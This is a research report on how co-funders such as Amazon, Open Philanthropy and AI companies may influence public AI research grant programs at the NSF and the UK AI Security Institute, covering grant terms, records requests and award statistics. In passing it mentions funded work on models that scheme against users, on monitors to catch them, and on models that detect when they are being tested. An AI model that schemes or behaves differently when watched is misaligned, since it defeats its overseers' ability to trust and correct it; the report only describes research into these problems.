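In the 2021 Fairness in AI call for proposals, the NSF warned grantees that Amazon might require reports in its own format, as well as phone calls, meetings or on-site reviews. NSF staff could join the calls and meetings. Grantees were to leave confidential information out of anything they gave Amazon. That rule protects unpublished ideas, but a team would still have to report its progress to a company that was paying part of its budget.

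Each team also had to send a senior researcher, or a replacement the NSF approved, to as many as two meetings a year with people from government and industry. One would be in Washington and the other "likely" in Seattle, Amazon's home city. The NSF often gathers its grantees, and it did not say Amazon would host, but such a meeting would let Amazon's researchers talk to every team in the program within a day or two.

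Amazon could advise teams that agreed to it and take students as interns, but its staff were not to "control or direct the research". The NSF also told researchers about Amazon's own research awards, which gave teams hoping for more money another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The foundations behind Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had less contact with grantees. The NSF promised to share information from the project reports with them. It also planned an annual meeting of grantees but did not say whether the foundations' staff would attend. The NSF planned to use standard grants, for which it normally commits the full amount at the start, so no one would have an easy opportunity to cut funding after a disappointing report.

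The foundations keep receiving information long after the last award. A four-year grant made at the end of fiscal year 2024 would run until about autumn 2028, with the final report due after that. By then they will know a good deal about which approaches worked, and they can use that knowledge in any program they fund, with or without the NSF.

### What the British department can do to a live project

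The *Grant Funding Agreement* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, is the template for Alignment Project grants that DSIT itself pays for. The posted copy still contains a comment in which an official asks whether a clause needs changing, so the signed agreements may differ slightly.

Under the template, grantees report monthly and can claim only for work they have already delivered and paid for. Suppose a team spends the program's average grant of about £450,000 evenly over six months, or £75,000 a month. It has until the tenth working day of the second month to claim for the first, and DSIT then has 30 days from approving the claim to pay. By the middle of the third month, the team could have spent £187,500 (2.5 × £75,000) without receiving anything. A small nonprofit may not be able to cover that, though a university usually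 can. The AI Security Institute was willing to consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

DSIT can also change what a team works on. After a review, it may raise or cut the grant, rewrite the performance measures or demand remedial work, and it can alter the project's scope on "reasonable written notice". The grantee is not allowed to change the project at all. Either side can end the agreement on 30 working days' notice, about six weeks, compared with three months in the department's standard terms. A partner with influence over the department could therefore affect projects already under way as well as the next call, though nothing suggests that a partner has tried.

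The department would have to make any such change itself. It awards these grants under a statutory power, section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965. That probably leaves it less room to share decisions with a partner than it would have under a department's general capacity to make grants.

A partner also can't redirect a DSIT-funded project just by offering the team more money. The grantee must tell DSIT about any outside funding for the same work before accepting it, and DSIT can refuse at its sole discretion.

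Another clause obliges grantees to provide visits, statistics and case studies for the department's "promotional and fundraising activities". The wording is probably standard, but in a fund that depends on partners, it means a grantee's results may help win the next contribution, and a project that impresses a partner is worth more to the institute than an equally good one that doesn't.

All of this applies only where DSIT pays. CIFAR, for example, can decide for itself whether to give its four Canadian teams a second year.

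### Who may use the results

Among the three programs' published documents, only the Fairness in AI call gives a company rights in the research. Grantees could file patents, but they had to give the NSF and Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free license with the right to sublicense. The license covered every invention and written work from the joint project, including the part that taxpayers paid for. If a university patented a way to detect bias in face recognition, it could not charge Amazon for using the method. The university could still try to sell licenses to Amazon's competitors, but Amazon could sublicense the method to them, which makes the patent worth less.

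The call also required teams to release their code under a permissive license such as BSD or Apache, which lets a company build the code into a closed product. The partners ruled out the GNU General Public License (GPL) and similar licenses, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own source code on the same terms. These terms suit Amazon, but they suit every other software company equally well, and a public agency has its own reasons to want results that anyone can use.

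A team that wanted to extend an established GPL-licensed tool could ask for an exception, but both the NSF and Amazon had to agree. Projects also needed approval from both before including outside code or inventions that would limit open-source release. Amazon could therefore block these requests, though it could not veto awards.

Grantees had to publish their results, data and software promptly, and could delay the data and software only while they filed a patent. The published terms gave them no right to see any company data, although the NSF had cited access to such data as a reason for the partnership. The call mentions only that Amazon might refer grantees to publicly available software, computing infrastructure or "other support".

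These conditions probably influenced the research less than the definition of fairness did. They would have deterred a team that hoped to build a business on a patent, or one committed to the GPL on principle. Most academics who planned to publish their code anyway would have given up little.

Under DSIT's template, the grantee keeps ownership and the department gets a broad license "for the purpose of supporting other projects". The department may sublicense, so it could perhaps let a partner running such a project use an invention. OpenAI or Anthropic would get no rights directly from this agreement.

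### Two planned endings and a dropped round

The NSF's original call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems limited the program to two fiscal years, 2023 and 2024. The partners had planned Fairness in AI to last three years. The NSF has since archived both calls. Neither ending is evidence that a co-funder was dissatisfied, since the partners would have needed a new agreement to continue.

The Alignment Project is different because its lead agency, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had promised another round. AISI announced the summer 2026 round along with the first grants, and in March it still expected to open that round. By August, AISI had posted a notice on its site that a similar program was unlikely that year. It did not explain the change, and it gave no name, budget or date for the other academic grants it mentioned.

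The clearest public change in between was in the institute's staff. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter issue of 15 June, that researchers from the institute's alignment team had formed a nonprofit called Sequent with Timaeus, an alignment research group. The nonprofit is now called Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Jacob Pfau, both of whom helped write the Alignment Project's research agenda. A third founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led the project's strategy and operations, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

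A program that coaches every shortlisted team for weeks would be hard to repeat without the staff who do the coaching. Their departure is a plausible reason for dropping the round, but neither organization has said so. The institute may also have had no budget for a second round after awarding more than £27 million in the first. A dispute with a co-funder seems less likely because the institute still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and the other partners in August, though organizations are often slow to update such lists.

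Resolution soon had far more money than the program its founders had left. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the nonprofit names the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, as its only initial funder. The grant is 32 times what the foundation recommended for the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while the NSF program took about a year to negotiate. The foundation also kept more control, because $52 million of the $160 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power.

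The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund research elsewhere, so some of the people who set a public fund's priorities can now choose outside projects with private money. The foundation is not among the Alignment Project's listed partners, so it did not leave that program to fund Resolution. But a foundation that can find an alternative this quickly has little need to put up with a public program it dislikes.

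### How the hope of renewal can give a co-funder influence

An agency that wants a co-funder to pay again has a reason to learn what the co-funder likes. The co-funder learns from reports what its money paid for, and at meetings it can react in front of the officials who will write the next call. For example, if a foundation employee praises a project on deceptive models at a grantee meeting, a program officer who hopes for another gift may add the topic to the next priority list without being asked. The foundation may never know it had any effect.

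No public evidence shows this happening in the three programs. The strength of the incentive depends on how much money is at risk:

expected gain from a concession = rise in the chance of renewal × money that depends on renewal

Suppose a foundation pays $5 million of a $20 million program, and officials think that adding its favorite topic would raise the chance that it renews from 50% to 70%. If the public money will continue either way, the expected gain is 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million, and officials should refuse if they believe the topic would do more than $1 million of damage to the program. If the agency would close the program without the foundation, the gain is 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million. The agency has less at stake, because it could spend its own $15 million on other research, but the people who run the program could lose the whole program.

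In this example, a public budget that survives one partner's exit therefore removes three quarters of the pressure. Having several co-funders can also help. If the new topic makes a second funder of the same size 20 percentage points less likely to renew, the agency gains nothing from the concession. This protection fails when the funders want the same thing, as several AI companies might, and it is weaker when one contribution is much larger than the rest.

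The co-funder may also have something to lose. A company that values having the NSF's name next to its own would lose that by leaving, so officials who realize this can say no even when the company threatens to leave.

Multi-year commitments postpone the pressure until they end. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF used one call for both deadlines, so the foundations' reaction to the first round could not change the second unless the agency revised the text. Grantees' reports could not have helped the foundations much either. First-round proposals were due on 26 May 2023, and grantees had to report at least 90 days before the end of each budget period. Even if the NSF had made awards that day with one-year budget periods, the first reports would not have been due until late February 2024, more than a month after the second deadline.

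Fairness in AI is a better test, because Amazon was still a partner when the NSF revised that call. The only significant change the NSF listed in 2021 was a new range for project budgets, $600,000 to $1 million, to fit expected demand and available funds. By then the NSF had also named face recognition as a topic, even though Amazon's own face recognition product had been criticized. Officials could still have left out other topics Amazon didn't want, and comparing the published calls wouldn't reveal that.

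## Finding out from the records who decided

Drafts, emails and minutes can show who influenced a program, but getting them may take months, and officials may black out the useful parts. It makes sense to start with the freely available records, which also help an outsider work out what to request later.

| Record | What it can prove | What it only asserts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
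| Call and its revisions | The rules for applicants and funders, and their dates | That officials will follow those rules | Who proposed each rule |
| Stored copies of web pages | That the wording changed between two dates | The reason for the change, if there is one | Who asked for it |
| Co-funder's grant page or announcement | What the co-funder claimed in public | Its motives and its lack of influence | Most terms and conditions |
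| Partnership agreement | The powers each funder accepted | That the funders will act as agreed | Informal requests |
| Committee notices and reports | That a panel met, or that outsiders checked some decisions | That the process was sound | Usually, the co-funder's part |
| Internal records | Who wrote what to whom, and when | The writer's account of why | Conversations, and anything officials withhold |

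### The call and its older versions

The NSF prints a document history at the top of each call. The history for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has only one entry, for the original posting, so the agency did all the drafting before it published the call.

A call for proposals is good evidence of what a co-funder's staff were allowed to do. The NSF barred the two foundations' employees from all proposals, but in the 2021 Fairness in AI call it let people affiliated with Amazon, including its consultants, take part within limits. The call doesn't show whether any of them did.

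The wording of a program page can also be a clue to who decided. On its page for Fairness in AI, the NSF wrote that "NSF and Amazon expect" varied perspectives to be critical, and that both encouraged proposals from certain institutions. An agency would not normally speak for a company without asking it, so Amazon probably saw this text before publication. The NSF's promise to keep Amazon out of selecting grantees doesn't cover choosing topics.

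News coverage can preserve details of an early version of a call for proposals. In 2019, VentureBeat reported that, according to researchers, Amazon would be able to review a project's budget and negotiate terms before signing. If the researchers read the call correctly, Amazon had some leverage over projects that the NSF had already selected.

### Comparing stored copies

Web archives such as the Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages. If two copies differ, the page changed sometime between those dates, but the copies don't show exactly when. For example, the Alignment Project's promise of a summer round disappeared from its site between two copies made about five months apart.

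An agency's list of changes may be incomplete. UK AISI's log for the 13 August 2025 version of its answers to applicants mentions only the addition of questions from a webinar. But the agency had also rewritten older answers, including the one on project length, and changed its description of the funding agreement from "not negotiable" to "typically not negotiable". Free software that compares two texts would find such changes in seconds.

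Comparing versions can also rule out an explanation. The version UK AISI published on launch day already allowed some funders to use their own scoring methods. OpenAI joined more than six months later, so the institute did not add that rule for OpenAI.

Documents for the same round can also conflict. In its guidance for applicants, the UK AI Security Institute defined an actionable project as one with results in line with the research priorities. On its website, it asked instead for results that could contribute to real-world applications, policy or safer AI systems. A researcher whose topic wasn't among the priorities would do better under the second definition, and it isn't clear which one the assessors used. The institute doesn't mention scoring by funders in its entry on the government's grants website, though the entry links to the full information.

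### What funders write about themselves

Press releases are good evidence that a funder joined a program, but not of what it could decide. At the launch, the UK government described the Alignment Project as led by the institute and "guided" by its advisory board. In February 2026, it wrote that the project "is led by a world-class expert advisory board". Nothing else suggests that the board had taken over, so the second release was probably worded carelessly.

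Lists of partners need the same caution. The February list omits the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which appears on both the launch list and the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 list. The most likely reason is that CIFAR pays on the Canadian institute's behalf, not that the institute left and rejoined.

On its grant page, Open Philanthropy described its $5 million as support for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in particular. This shows what the foundation intended the money for, but not that it made that purpose a binding condition. The gift letter would show whether it did. The public award list for Fairness in AI is also incomplete, because the budgets shown cover only the agency's portion, according to the NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

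### The missing agreements

No signed agreement between the NSF and Amazon, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures appears to be public. The same is true of any agreement between the British science department and the Alignment Project's funders. The department did post a template for its grants, but it is for contracts with researchers rather than funders. An agency may still have released an agreement to someone who requested it without posting it online.

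The partner's website is worth checking even when the agency keeps its own copy of their agreement private. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a published agreement with the NSF, covers research, education and workforce development, including in AI. An NSF agreement can therefore be made public, at least when the partner is another public body.

The NSF's 2026 template for such memoranda is a guide to what other records may exist besides the management plan. There may be written accounts of any disagreement that the partners couldn't settle informally. The NSF and its partner also both keep copies of the conflict-of-interest forms that the partner's employees sign, which would identify the employees cleared to read proposals. The template is newer than both American programs, so a requester should describe these records by purpose as well as by name.

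### Committee records at the NSF

The NSF announces meetings of its review panels in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. A notice shows that a panel was due to meet and whether the public could attend, but not whether a foundation's employee was in the room.

An outsider can learn more from the reports of committees of visitors, groups of outside experts who periodically examine a sample of the NSF's award and refusal files. They comment on the choice of reviewers, the handling of conflicts of interest and the balance of the portfolio, and the NSF publishes their reports with its replies. Because the committees read confidential files, anything they wrote about a co-funder would be good evidence. But one report may cover hundreds of decisions across a whole division, so the lack of any mention of a program with about 20 grants would prove very little.

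British government departments regularly publish lists of meetings that ministers and the most senior officials have with outside organizations. An entry can show that a company met a minister in a given month, but the stated purpose is usually only a few words long. The lists don't normally include meetings with the staff who write funding calls.

### Requests under US law

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency has 20 working days to respond, though it often takes much longer. It doesn't have to answer questions or create new records, so a request should describe documents. For a jointly funded program, the most useful are:

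- the gift letter, memorandum and management plan, with any amendments;
- drafts of the call that the agency sent to the co-funder, and the replies;
- confidentiality and conflict-of-interest forms signed by the co-funder's staff;
- the record of what observers received, and on what date.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice and drafts written before a decision, so officials will probably withhold their own discussion of a draft call. A co-funder's comments are harder to protect. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover letters from Native American tribes who were advising the government while pursuing their own interests. The NSF could reply that a foundation, unlike the tribes, wasn't competing with anyone for a benefit. If the requester wins that argument, they may get the foundation's comment without the officials'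 response, which is still useful because anyone can compare the comment with the published call.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company's research plans could qualify. Terms that the company negotiated with the agency fit less well, because the agency helped write them. The agency normally warns a company before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop the release, as Chrysler did in *Chrysler v. Brown*.

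FOIA's Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, is one reason reviewers' names stay secret. Rejected applicants receive their own reviews, so a group of them could pool these and learn more about how a panel judged a topic than most outsiders could through a records request.

Since 2016, an agency can withhold an exempt record only if it also reasonably foresees that releasing it would do harm, or if another law forbids the release. It has to hand over any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to list what it withheld and why. That list could show that a foundation employee commented on the call for proposals on a particular day.

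The act doesn't cover Amazon's or a foundation's own files. But Amazon made separate agreements with the winning teams, and some of those teams may have been at public universities. State public records laws could cover the universities' copies of those agreements, though many states have exemptions for research.

### Requests under British law

The UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives a right to information, not just documents, so an outsider can ask the science department a question, such as how many full applications each partner scored. The department must normally answer within 20 working days if it holds the information and no exemption applies. It can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which is 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. A question about one decision in one round is much less likely to exceed that limit than a request for "all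 correspondence" with OpenAI.

| Information | Likely US exemption | Likely UK exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' drafts and advice | 5 | Section 35 (government policy) or 36 (free and frank discussion) |
| Reviewers' identities | 6 | Section 40 (personal data) |
| A co-funder's commercial information | 4 | Section 41 (confidences) or 43 (commercial interests) |
| Confidential information from a foreign government | 1, if properly classified | Section 27 (international relations) |

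Sections 27, 35, 36 and 43 are subject to a public interest test, so the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. Officials will argue that disclosure would make partners less frank or less generous. That argument is weaker now that the institute has awarded the first round's grants and dropped the second round. An unhappy requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner for free.

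Section 41 has no such test, but it applies only to information that the department obtained from someone else. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal decided that an airport owner's agreement with Ryanair did not meet that condition, because the two sides had made the agreement together. For the same reason, Section 41 might not cover an agreement between the department and OpenAI, although it could still cover particular facts about OpenAI's business.

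Among the partners, UK Research and Innovation is subject to the UK's Freedom of Information Act, but Parliament exempted the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Canada and Australia have their own access laws, so a request there may turn up the same agreement. The UK act also covers British universities that won grants, and they may hold agreements with the partners that paid them.

### How strong is the evidence of steering?

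A document can prove that a co-funder took part without proving that the co-funder changed anything. The scale below ranks evidence that a co-funder influenced a call for proposals, from weak to strong.

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports | What might still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A distinctive phrase that matches the co-funder's material | A drafter knew the material or a common source | An official had read widely |
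| 2 | A meeting or agreement that let the co-funder comment | The co-funder had an opportunity | It used the meeting to discuss money |
| 3 | A message asking for a specific change | The co-funder tried to steer | Officials ignored it |
| 4 | Dated drafts with tracked comments, where the change follows the request | The request probably changed the text | Officials had already planned the change |
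| 5 | A decision record that gives the request as the reason, and an earlier plan without the change | The co-funder changed the call | The official misremembered or wanted to flatter a donor |

Suppose an agency's draft of 3 November includes research on adversaries, a foundation asks the agency on 10 November to exclude it, and the draft of 14 November leaves it out. This sequence is grade 4 evidence. But if an official had already emailed colleagues on 1 November to propose the same exclusion, the foundation's request may have made no difference. That email would matter more than either draft, so a requester should ask for records from before the co-funder's first comment.

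The same reasoning applies to awards. Permission to score proposals is grade 2, and a partner's actual scores are grade 3. Rankings from both before and after the partner scored would be grade 4, and minutes explaining why the order changed would be grade 5.

The public record supports no more than grade 2 for any of the three main programs. The evidence for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is matching phrases and a reported year of negotiation. Amazon probably saw the Fairness in AI text, and the Alignment Project's funders were allowed to score. The British ranking of CIFAR's four Canadian projects is missing from the public record.

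A low grade may mean only that nobody has released the better records. Even a complete file could lack any record of a phone call. But if an agency searches properly and finds no comments from a co-funder, outsiders should lower their estimate of the co-funder's influence, especially if the file contains the co-funder's emails on other subjects.

### Disclosures that would answer most questions

Funders could make most requests unnecessary by publishing a few things themselves.

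| Disclosure | Cost in confidentiality or candor | Who already does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement between funders, without bank details or trade secrets | Future partners would see what earlier ones obtained | The U.S. Department of Labor, for its memorandum with the NSF |
| Who commented on the draft call, and which changes the agency accepted | Some people would comment less frankly; publishing after the deadline would help | UK AISI in part, by naming the authors of its research agenda |
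| Names of all reviewers, not linked to proposals | In a small field, applicants might guess who reviewed them | The US National Institutes of Health, which posts panel rosters |
| Who chose and who paid for each project | A partner might be embarrassed by its choices | CIFAR in part, by naming the projects its program funded |
| How many proposals each partner scored, and how many results changed | Almost none, if the numbers are totals | None of the funders in the three main programs |

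The totals in the last row would be the easiest to publish first, since they expose no applicant, reviewer or trade secret. Publishing the agreements would also help potential donors by showing them where other funders had drawn the boundaries of a partnership. After the 2025 meeting between the NSF and philanthropic organizations, the Federation of American Scientists concluded that clear guidance on the mechanisms and boundaries of partnerships would help foundations move "from interest to action".

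## Comparing the projects funded with and without co-funders

If a co-funder steers a program, its influence should be visible in which projects win, even if the emails about it stay secret. Nobody can observe what the agency would have funded alone, so the closest substitute is a similar program that the same agency ran without the co-funder. An outsider can sort both sets of projects by topic, compare each topic's share, and then consider what else could explain a difference.

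### Choosing the comparison program

An analyst can compare the co-funded awards from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with awards from the NSF's ordinary programs in machine learning, formal methods, or cyber-physical systems such as aircraft and robots. If the co-funded awards resemble the usual ones in cyber-physical systems, the foundations probably funded more of what the agency already supported. The machine learning awards would be a better baseline for testing whether the program moved researchers from accuracy to safety. The analyst should choose the comparison before looking at the results, since one of the three is likely to support the answer the analyst hopes for.

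The comparison group should include every research award of similar size from the same years. Searching the NSF's database for "safety" would be quicker but would select the comparison projects by what the test is supposed to measure.

A new program also draws proposals away from the old ones. Suppose the ordinary programs fund 10 AI safety projects a year. Then a co-funded program opens and funds 11, while the ordinary programs fall to 4 because researchers have sent their proposals to the new one. The comparison within that year is 11 against 4, but the agency's total rose from 10 to 15, so the new program added only 5 projects. The analyst therefore also needs data from the years before the launch.

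In Britain, the obvious pair to compare is the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund, which the same institute opened less than five months apart. The Challenge Fund has no private co-funder and a budget of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would pay for at least 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, so about half of its subject matter overlaps with the Alignment Project's.

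The two funds also differ in ways unrelated to steering. The Challenge Fund accepts only universities and nonprofits, while some Alignment Project funders also accepted companies. The largest Alignment Project grants are also five times the size of the Challenge Fund's largest. A fair test would use only alignment and control projects from universities and nonprofits that cost no more than £200,000, which might leave a handful from each fund.

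Some researchers probably considered both funds. UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports over a hundred applications in the fund's first three months, and UK AISI later answered a question about whether unsuccessful applicants could reuse their proposals for the Alignment Project. From 30 July 2025, anyone with an alignment proposal had good reason to ask the Alignment Project for up to £1 million instead of asking the Challenge Fund for up to £200,000. The Challenge Fund's later awards may therefore include less alignment research, so the Challenge Fund's first five months are the better baseline.

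The Alignment Project is also large for its field. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, estimated that the foundation spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, or three times as much. A fund of that size can change what the field works on, including the projects an analyst might use as a baseline.

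The British comparison isn't possible yet because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not list the Challenge Fund's awards on its grants page. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* names the 20 winners of its systemic safety grants, worth up to £200,000 each. But AISI designed those grants for research on society, not models, so their topics would differ from the Alignment Project's regardless of who funded them.

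### What the NSF and the foundations bought

The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is small enough to classify by hand. Each project below gets one code, based on the kind of AI system named in its title or the NSF's summary. Projects that aren't tied to a particular kind count as general methods. The researchers' other work doesn't affect the code.

| Kind of system | Lead universities | Projects | Share |
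|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | Princeton; Virginia Tech and UC Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta | 5 | 45% |
| General methods for learning systems | Wisconsin-Madison; Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania and UC Berkeley | 4 | 36% |
| Generative AI | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois | 2 | 18% |

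One of the Pennsylvania projects is borderline. It develops a general method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but its team includes robotics experts. Reclassifying it would make the counts 6, 3 and 2.

NSF announced a total of $10.9 million but did not list amounts for individual projects, so we can't calculate exact shares of the money from its announcement. The call capped projects at $1.5 million, however, so the two on generative AI got at most $3 million, or 28% of the total. These counts also leave out the second group, whose proposals were due in January 2024. Completing the counts would require finding those awards in NSF's database.

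The co-funder's own grants are a second useful comparison because they show what it prefers to fund. Good Ventures' 2022 list of alignment grants starts with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and names at least six recipients. None of the NSF's 11 summaries mentions interpretability, even though the agency had invited such work. Six describe projects meant to provide guarantees, assurances or verification, the traditional concerns of formal methods.

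This is some evidence against the foundations having steered the awards toward their own favorite subjects. It is weaker evidence against steering in general, because a funder may want others to do work it isn't already paying for. Open Philanthropy had described its grant as support for research that could guarantee safety, and by that standard it got what it wanted. Similarly, when OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it wrote that leading companies are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and it was paying for independent work outside them. If OpenAI steered a fund, it might therefore steer it toward more mathematics rather than the kind of research OpenAI does itself.

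### Thirty-four Fairness in AI projects

Fairness in AI made 21 awards in its first two rounds and 13 in its third, according to the 2022 award announcement on the Amazon Science website. NSF named 11 projects in the second round, in 2021, so the first must have had 10. The table covers the 24 projects from 2021 and 2022.

The coding uses only project titles because the available descriptions differ in length. The NSF described each 2021 project in one sentence, while the 2022 projects have full summaries, which are more likely to mention a hospital or a court. A project counts as general methods if its title names neither a setting nor a technology.

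| Topic in the title | 2021 | 2022 | Total | Share of 24 | Listed money, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, education, justice and public services | 4 | 4 | 8 | 33% | $2.04M (33%) |
| Image, speech and language technology | 3 | 2 | 5 | 21% | $0.89M (14%) |
| Hiring, pricing and marketing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8% | $0.39M (6%) |
| General methods | 3 | 6 | 9 | 38% | $2.93M (47%) |

Reading the summaries would change how a few projects are coded. For example, the Michigan State project "Fair representation learning" is about face recognition, and moving it to the image, speech and language category would raise that category's count to 6 of 24.

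Eight of the projects deal with things Amazon sells or does: two on computer vision and one each on language technology, face recognition, speech recognition, machine translation, online purchase prediction, and auctions and pricing. A ninth uses language technology to explain legal documents. Together they make up about a third of the total, but a project related to Amazon's business is not necessarily useful to the company. The Columbia project on auctions and pricing, for example, aims to protect people from discriminatory advertising and prices, which an online retailer might find either helpful or embarrassing.

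None of the 24 summaries describes a study of whether an agency or company should stop using a system altogether. The program's critics predicted this gap in 2019. But the NSF required new computer science from every team, and that requirement would have produced the same gap with no company involved. According to the NSF, some awards in 2022 went to groups with social scientists as well as AI experts, so the teams were broader than the titles suggest.

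### The missing third of the money

The 13 amounts that Amazon Science lists for 2022 add up to about $6.26 million, but Amazon and the NSF announced up to $9.5 million. The list probably leaves out Amazon's contribution, as the NSF's own award listing does. Ten of the 13 amounts are below $600,000, the minimum for a whole project in that year's call.

If the teams received the full $9.5 million and Amazon paid the difference, it contributed $3.24 million, or 34%, well short of the half it had planned to pay over the life of the program. Because the figure was "up to" $9.5 million, the total and Amazon's share may both have been smaller.

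The missing Amazon money limits what the last column of the table can show. The two image, speech and language projects from 2022 received $0.89 million from the NSF. They would account for 9% of $9.5 million if Amazon gave them nothing, and 21% if it raised each to the $1 million maximum. Amazon may have had a say in how the partners split each budget, so its preferences would show up in the missing amounts. But six of the 13 NSF amounts are within $2 of each other, at about $392,993, so those six look more like the result of a standard formula than of a separate judgment about each team.

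### Ten Alignment Project awards

The UK AI Security Institute links to a full list of awardees but describes only three projects in its announcement. CIFAR describes four more, which may or may not be among the 60. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two others: a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, and a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced the tenth, which is about whether models can detect when someone is testing them. The comparison here is based on the main question in each summary.

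| Main question | Projects | Count |
|---|---|---|
| How does training produce safe or unsafe systems? | Silverstein and Ganguli; Kahn; Van Roy | 3 |
| How can developers build or correct a system? | LawZero; Kong; Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | 3 |
| How do incentives and rules affect AI systems? | Bergemann and Morris; Jin | 2 |
| How can testers catch rare failures or evasion? | Jiang; ELLIS Institute | 2 |

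These ten projects are not a fair sample, so the table can't show what the other 50 or so are like. The institute picked its three to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and universities publicize their own grant winners.

CIFAR is the only co-funder with known projects, and its four projects (Jin, Kong, Kahn and Jiang) fall into four different rows. I see no sign that CIFAR favored one subject, but four projects would be unlikely to reveal a preference unless it was extreme.

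The AI Safety Fund shows what a fund close to industry supports without a public lead agency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grantees had answered calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users, which would also suit the Alignment Project. Another is working on detecting biological threats, which the Alignment Project's call would exclude. An analyst could therefore compare the two portfolios only on the kinds of work that both programs' calls allow.

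### Records that mislead

Several universities can share one NSF project, and each may have its own award number. The 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects involve 18 university roles, counting each university once per project. If every role had its own record, counting records would give 18 awards instead of 11. The topic shares would barely change (autonomous systems would be 8 of 18, or 44%), but the sample would look nearly two thirds larger than it is, making the results of any statistical test look more certain than they are.

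A researcher who changes universities can also take a grant with them. The NSF may then close the first award and open another for the remaining work, so the project appears twice. Grouping records by title and lead researcher catches most of these cases. The analyst should then count the project once and check that the first award's total no longer includes the money that moved to the second.

The length of a British project is a poor guide to who funded it. UK AISI had recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but the ELLIS Institute says its grant comes from the British science department, runs for two years and can pay for five full-time researchers.

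Coders who know which projects had a co-funder can also introduce errors, because they may see its influence in every borderline case. Someone else should remove the program names, mix the two sets of projects together and give them to two coders who work separately. The larger the share of projects on which the coders disagree, the less reliable the counts are.

### Eight of 20 against 20 of 100

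Suppose a co-funded program made 20 awards, 8 of them on deceptive models, and a comparison program made 100 awards, 20 of them on that topic. The shares are 40% and 20%, so the co-funded program seems to place twice as much emphasis on the topic.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Put all 120 projects in a hat, including the 28 on deceptive models, and draw 20 at random. On average, 4.7 of the 20 will be on the topic (20 × 28 ÷ 120). The chance of drawing exactly *k* is:

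P(k) = C(28, k) × C(92, 20 − k) ÷ C(120, 20)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance of exactly 8 is 3.8%, and the chance of 8 or more is 5.5%. A co-funder could also have reduced work on the topic, so the usual version of the test also counts low results that are at least as unlikely as 8, which here are 0 and 1. The total is then 7.9%, which is above the customary 5% threshold.

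The result depends heavily on a single project:

| Co-funded awards on the topic | Share of 20 | Two-sided chance result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 15% |
| 8 | 40% | 7.9% |
| 9 | 45% | 2.4% |

One disputed code can therefore turn an unremarkable difference into a publishable one. The approximate 95% confidence interval makes the same point in percentage points:

20 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) × 100 = 20 ± 23

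The true difference could be anywhere from −3 to 43 percentage points. If each program had made 100 awards and the shares were the same, a gap this large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. Enlarging only the comparison group would not narrow the range enough, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 co-funded awards.

The actual programs are no bigger than this. Two of the first 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards went to generative AI. If those 11 are treated as a sample of what the program tended to fund, the 95% interval for generative AI's share is 2% to 52%. An ordinary program could have produced that result whether it tended to give generative AI 10% of its awards or 40%. None of the 11 went to interpretability, but even that is compatible with a program that tended to give it about a fifth of its awards.

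Analysts also have to choose their topic in advance. If they run independent tests on ten topics, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level by luck is up to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Shares of money are even less reliable than counts of awards, since a single large grant can dominate them. In the 2022 Fairness in AI round, a Pittsburgh project on bias in maps was 1 of 13 awards but received 12% of the listed money.

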